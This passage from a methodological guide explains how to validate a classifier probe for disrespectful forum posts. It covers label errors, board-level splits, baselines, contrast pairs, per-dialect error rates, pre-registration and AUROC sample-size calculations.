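Larson and Leach tested both methods on their test pages, using eleven models. Confident learning flagged 10.5% to 22.8% of the labels that their review had judged wrong or doubtful, and the simpler rule flagged 23.5% to 38.4%. Confident learning flagged the fewest of these labels when it used the most accurate model. Larson and Leach explain that the errors follow patterns that recur in the training and test pages, so a good model learns them. For example, 84% of the wrongly labelled "letters" that they could reassign were memos. The flags still help decide which pages to read first, because 40% to 57% of the pages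 that confident learning flagged had a bad label, compared with 12% of all pages.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that looks at which of a network's weights each training example would change, and tests whether the pattern fits better under another label. It found wrong labels well even after the network had memorised them. But it won't help much with a linear probe with a single output, because the gradient there is $(p-y)x$, and once the method has removed its sign and length, the pattern is the same for both labels. The team would have to fine-tune a whole network to use the method, and 200 posts are very few for that.

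Relabelling can't reveal a habit that the team and the regulars share. It also doesn't settle whose view the platform should enforce.

### 2. Split by source, author and topic

A random split puts posts by the same author, or from the same thread, into both the training and the test set. Larson and Leach found that 35% of their test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, such as the same form filled in differently. The forum has similar duplicates in copied jokes and replies that quote each other. The team should put all of an author's posts, and all of a thread, in the same set. It should then leave one whole board at a time out of training and test the probe on that board.

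Suppose the 200 posts come from four boards, with 25 disrespectful and 25 acceptable posts from each. The team trains the probe on three boards, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this for every board. Fomin (2026) ran this kind of test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using collections of malicious and harmless prompts. A logistic regression probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 0.912 when the tested collection was left out of training.

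Some of that drop may come from the calculation, because the 0.912 pools scores from a different probe for each collection, and those probes may not score on the same scale. But accuracy also fell within single collections, by 1 to 25 percentage points. The forum team should calculate a separate AUROC for each board.

Taking equal numbers of both classes from every board stops the probe from using the board as a cue. Most of Fomin's collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could score well by recognising the collection. A classifier could identify the collection from raw activations 89% of the time. Balance isn't a full remedy, though, because the gap was still 12.5 points on five collections that contained both kinds of prompt.

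With an SAE probe, the team can also check which features depend on a single board. It refits the probe without each board in turn and computes, for feature $j$,

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight in the full probe and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight without board $i$. A value near 1 means the weight is stable, and a value near or below zero means it depends on one board. By this measure, Fomin classed 28% to 44% of the most important features as shortcuts. Some of them may be harmless, since two features that carry the same information can trade weight whenever the training data change.

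Fifty posts per board give only a rough score. A probe that guessed at random would score above 0.60 on about one board in nine.

Leaving out a board also can't reveal a shortcut that works on every board. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked question-answering models trained on SQuAD by how little they relied on five known shortcuts, and compared this with rankings by test score. The ranking on ordinary SQuAD test questions agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking (a correlation of 0.70), while the ranking on NaturalQuestions, a dataset from another source, hardly agreed with it (0.09). They compared only a small set of models, so the correlations are imprecise. But models they trained on the other datasets relied on the same kinds of shortcut, which would explain why a test on such a dataset can miss them.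 If disrespectful posts contain more swearing on all four boards, a probe that detects only swearing could score well on each board the forum team leaves out.

### 3. Compare with simple baselines

The team should train two simple classifiers on the same splits, one using the post's length and the time it appeared, and one counting words and two-word phrases. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a collection of fake news, includes classifiers that use only an article's metadata and treats their success as a reason to doubt the benchmark.

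A strong baseline means a shortcut is available, but the probe may not depend on it. On Larson and Leach's pages, a classifier that saw only the identification codes stamped during litigation chose the right category 69% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When Larson and Leach removed the codes, a leading model lost only 11 points, so it had learned much more than the codes.

The comparison also needs enough posts. If the probe scores 0.90 and the word-count classifier 0.85 on the team's 40 test posts, the difference has a standard error of about 0.06 (assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two scores), so the team can't tell which is better. Even if the word-count classifier scores poorly, the probe may still rely on a shortcut that word counts miss, such as sarcastic punctuation.

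### 4. Test on matched pairs

Pairs of posts can separate cues that always occur together in the sample. The team needs two kinds:

- **The concept changes and the style stays.** "That's a bloody clever fix" becomes "That's a bloody stupid fix".
- **The style changes and the concept stays.** A regular rewrites a polite post in the board's dialect, or removes the swearing from a friendly one.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that the people who know the task best make pairs of the first kind by editing real test examples by hand. They should do this without looking at the model's answers, since otherwise their edits may drift towards that model's particular mistakes. Gardner and colleagues found that about a person-week was enough to produce 1,000 good examples for many datasets. They count a set as correct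 only if the model gets every version right. A probe that flags all swearing gets one post right in each "bloody" pair, so its accuracy is 50% but its score on pairs is zero, while random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right.

Pairs of the second kind need a control. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed almost as many answers (14.1%), so the first figure alone is not good evidence of gender bias. The forum team should therefore also paraphrase each post without changing its dialect, editing about as many words as the dialect version does, and compare the two effects on the probe's score.

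Equal rates of change don't rule out bias, because they don't measure direction. Suppose both kinds of rewrite change the decision on 14 posts in 100. If the paraphrases add seven flags and remove seven, while the dialect versions add 14 and remove none, only the dialect versions have a consistent effect. Yang and colleagues recommend detecting such effects with a regression on the signed change, and used it to find a small but clear gender bias in a model that guessed people's occupations from biographies.

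Someone outside the team needs to check the contrasting pairs written for a probe. For *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), 31 raters judged 180 pairs written for concept probes, and only 119 were clean on the first pass. In *Meaning Contracts* (2026), raters who saw no model output and did not know the hypothesis agreed with the intended answer on 179 of 180 comparisons. A language model is a risky substitute for such raters. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may approve the pairs that similar models already get right, which would remove the most informative cases.

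As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, such pairs can only show that a classifier is wrong. A probe that passes may still use a cue that nobody thought to vary.

### 5. Score each group at the threshold

The team should report false alarms and misses separately for each dialect and language, at the threshold it plans to use. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) instead proposes a single consistency score, which subtracts the average gap in accuracy between the standard language and its dialects from 1. Take the biased probe from the theoretical example, with $\Gamma$ twice as long as $\Delta$:

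| Posts | Harmless posts flagged | Disrespectful posts caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | 44% | 96% | 76% |
| Standard language | 7% | 66% | 80% |

The accuracies differ by four points, so this probe gets a consistency score of 0.96. The difference is small because the extra disrespectful posts the probe catches almost offset its extra false alarms on dialect posts.

The team should calculate these rates twice, against its own labels and against the regulars'. It can also retrain the probe on the regulars' labels to find out how much of the bias comes from its own. If the retrained probe flags 16% of new harmless dialect posts instead of 44%, the team's labels caused most of those errors.

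Rates measured on small groups are imprecise. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) shows that confidence intervals widen when a group is rare in the sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false alarm rates of 44% and 7%, the team needs about 21 harmless posts from each group. If the rates are 10% and 5%, it needs about 435 from each. Comparing rates by group also won't reveal unfair treatment of a group the team hasn't labeled.

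### 6. Freeze the probe

By now the team has probably changed the probe several times. Before the final test, it should freeze the weights, the layer, the method for combining tokens and the threshold, and write down which result would count as failure. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), a study of what models compute internally, marks which analyses the researchers registered in advance. When one model scored 0.79 against a preset minimum of 0.80, they recorded a mixed result instead of lowering the minimum.

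A team that picks the layer with the best score on the final test can get a good score by chance. Suppose a probe has no skill at any of 32 layers and the test has 50 posts of each class. If the layers' scores were independent, the best would average 0.62. Real layers are correlated, so the effect is smaller, but the team should still choose the layer by its average result on the left-out boards.

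Freezing a bad probe does not improve it. If the team adjusts the probe again after seeing the final result, those posts become validation data, and the team needs new posts for a final test.

### 7. Label a fresh sample of the target text

The final test should use recent posts from the whole platform, including boards the team has never sampled, and people who know each board should label its posts. This is the only step that measures the probe on the text it will be used on.

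If only 1% of posts are disrespectful, the team would have to label about 5,000 randomly sampled posts to find 50 disrespectful ones. It could save work by labelling, say, 300 flagged and 300 unflagged posts and weighting the results by each group's size. This gives a good estimate of how many flags are correct but a poor one of how many disrespectful posts the probe misses. In the earlier example of 100,000 daily posts, the probe catches 90% of disrespectful posts, and only 100 of the 89,200 unflagged posts are disrespectful. About 71% of the time, a sample of 300 unflagged posts will contain none of those 100, and the team will estimate that the probe catches every disrespectful post. If the sample contains one, it will be counted as about 297 posts, and the estimated catch rate will drop to 75%.

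The team can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and by checking posts that users have reported. The result still describes the platform only in the month of the sample, so the team needs to repeat the test when the slang or the boards change.

### How many posts a test needs

If a probe has no skill, its AUROC will vary around 0.5 from one test set to the next. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, the standard deviation is

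$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\, n_+ n_-}}.$$

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, use this standard formula to work out how large a test must be. For 50 positives and 50 negatives,

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{101}{12 \times 50 \times 50}} = 0.058.$$

A test with a 5% false positive rate has an 80% chance of detecting skill in a probe whose true AUROC is about $0.5 + 2.49\,\sigma_0$.

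| Disrespectful posts | Acceptable posts | Spread at chance | True AUROC needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.092 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 990 | 0.092 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.058 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.041 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.018 | 0.55 |

If 1% of posts are disrespectful, a random sample of 1,000 would not estimate AUROC more precisely than the team's 40 balanced test posts. Precision is limited by the number of posts in the rarer class, and the random sample would contain only about 10 disrespectful posts, compared with 20 in the balanced set.

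The team will usually want to know how good the probe is, as well as whether it beats chance. A good probe's measured AUROC varies less from sample to sample than that of a probe at chance, but it can still vary widely in a small test. With 20 posts of each class, the measured AUROC of a probe whose true AUROC is 0.90 has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so scores between 0.80 and 1.00 would be unsurprising.

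The formula assumes that the probe never trained on the test posts. The spread is wider if the team pools scores from cross-validation, which tests each post with a probe trained on the others. Hai and Li measured a spread of 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value in valid runs, and allow for 1.4 times to be safe. With that allowance, a test needs about twice as many posts.

### When only some texts carry the signal

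A low AUROC can also mean that most of the texts contain nothing to detect. Suppose the team wants to know whether an author's region can be predicted from a layer, since a probe for disrespect could use region as a shortcut. Every author has a region, but perhaps only 30% of posts contain any dialect words.

Hai and Li derive the highest AUROC a probe can reach in such a case. Let $\alpha$ be the share of texts that carry the signal, $s$ the distance between the two classes among those texts, in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. Then

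$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}.$$

They call this the purity law. To see where it comes from, draw one post from each region. With probability $\alpha^2$ both contain dialect words, and the probe has the full distance $s$ to work with. With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ only one does. The other post lies halfway between the two classes, so the distance is $s/2$. Otherwise neither post contains a clue and the probe can only guess. If the classes are so far apart that both values of $\Phi$ are practically 1, then $\alpha = 0.3$ gives

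$$0.09 + 0.42 + \frac{0.49}{2} = 0.755.$$

So a probe that recognises the dialect perfectly whenever it appears can't be expected to score above 0.755. A team that saw 0.70 might wrongly conclude that the layer contains little information about region.

Hai and Li tested the law on six language models, with probes for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence mentioned the attribute, all 24 probes had an AUROC of 1.000. When 30% of 300 sentences mentioned it, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to the limited training data.

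The law assumes that the signal is equally common in both classes, that the texts carrying it form two normally distributed clusters with the same spread, and that the remaining texts lie midway between the clusters and carry no information about the label. Hai and Li made the last condition true by giving the neutral sentences random labels, so the good fit partly follows from their design. Real text may not meet this condition. Their gender probes could partly distinguish stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in sentences that never mentioned gender, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87. Where labels follow such stereotypes, a probe can score above the maximum the law predicts.

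The law also doesn't fit the forum's main task, because the two classes are not equally likely to contain signs of disrespect. Acceptable posts have no disrespect to detect. Suppose that 20% of disrespectful posts look acceptable without the rest of the thread, and that the probe perfectly separates the other 80% from the acceptable posts. Its AUROC is then at most $0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.90$, and more training data can't raise that limit.

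### No effect found, or too few examples

Detecting a signal that appears in few texts requires a large test. Even if a probe recognises the dialect perfectly, its AUROC for the author's region is at most 0.595 when 10% of posts contain dialect words and 0.549 when 5% do. By the formula for the spread, the team would need about 230 test posts in the first case and 870 in the second, half from each region, for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A probe trained on limited data scores below these maximum AUROCs, so it would need more posts. Hai and Li advise reporting a null result from a smaller test as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased".

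The forum's main concern is the gap in false alarms between dialect posts and other posts. The team should decide before the test how large a gap it would act on, for example three percentage points, and then look at the whole confidence interval. Suppose the probe flags 4 of 40 harmless dialect posts and 2 of 40 other harmless posts. The five-point gap is not statistically significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so a wide range of gaps remains plausible. If the probe instead flags 55 of 1,000 harmless dialect posts and 50 of 1,000 other harmless posts, the interval runs from −1.5 to +2.5 points. Neither test finds a significant difference, but only the second rules out a gap of three points.
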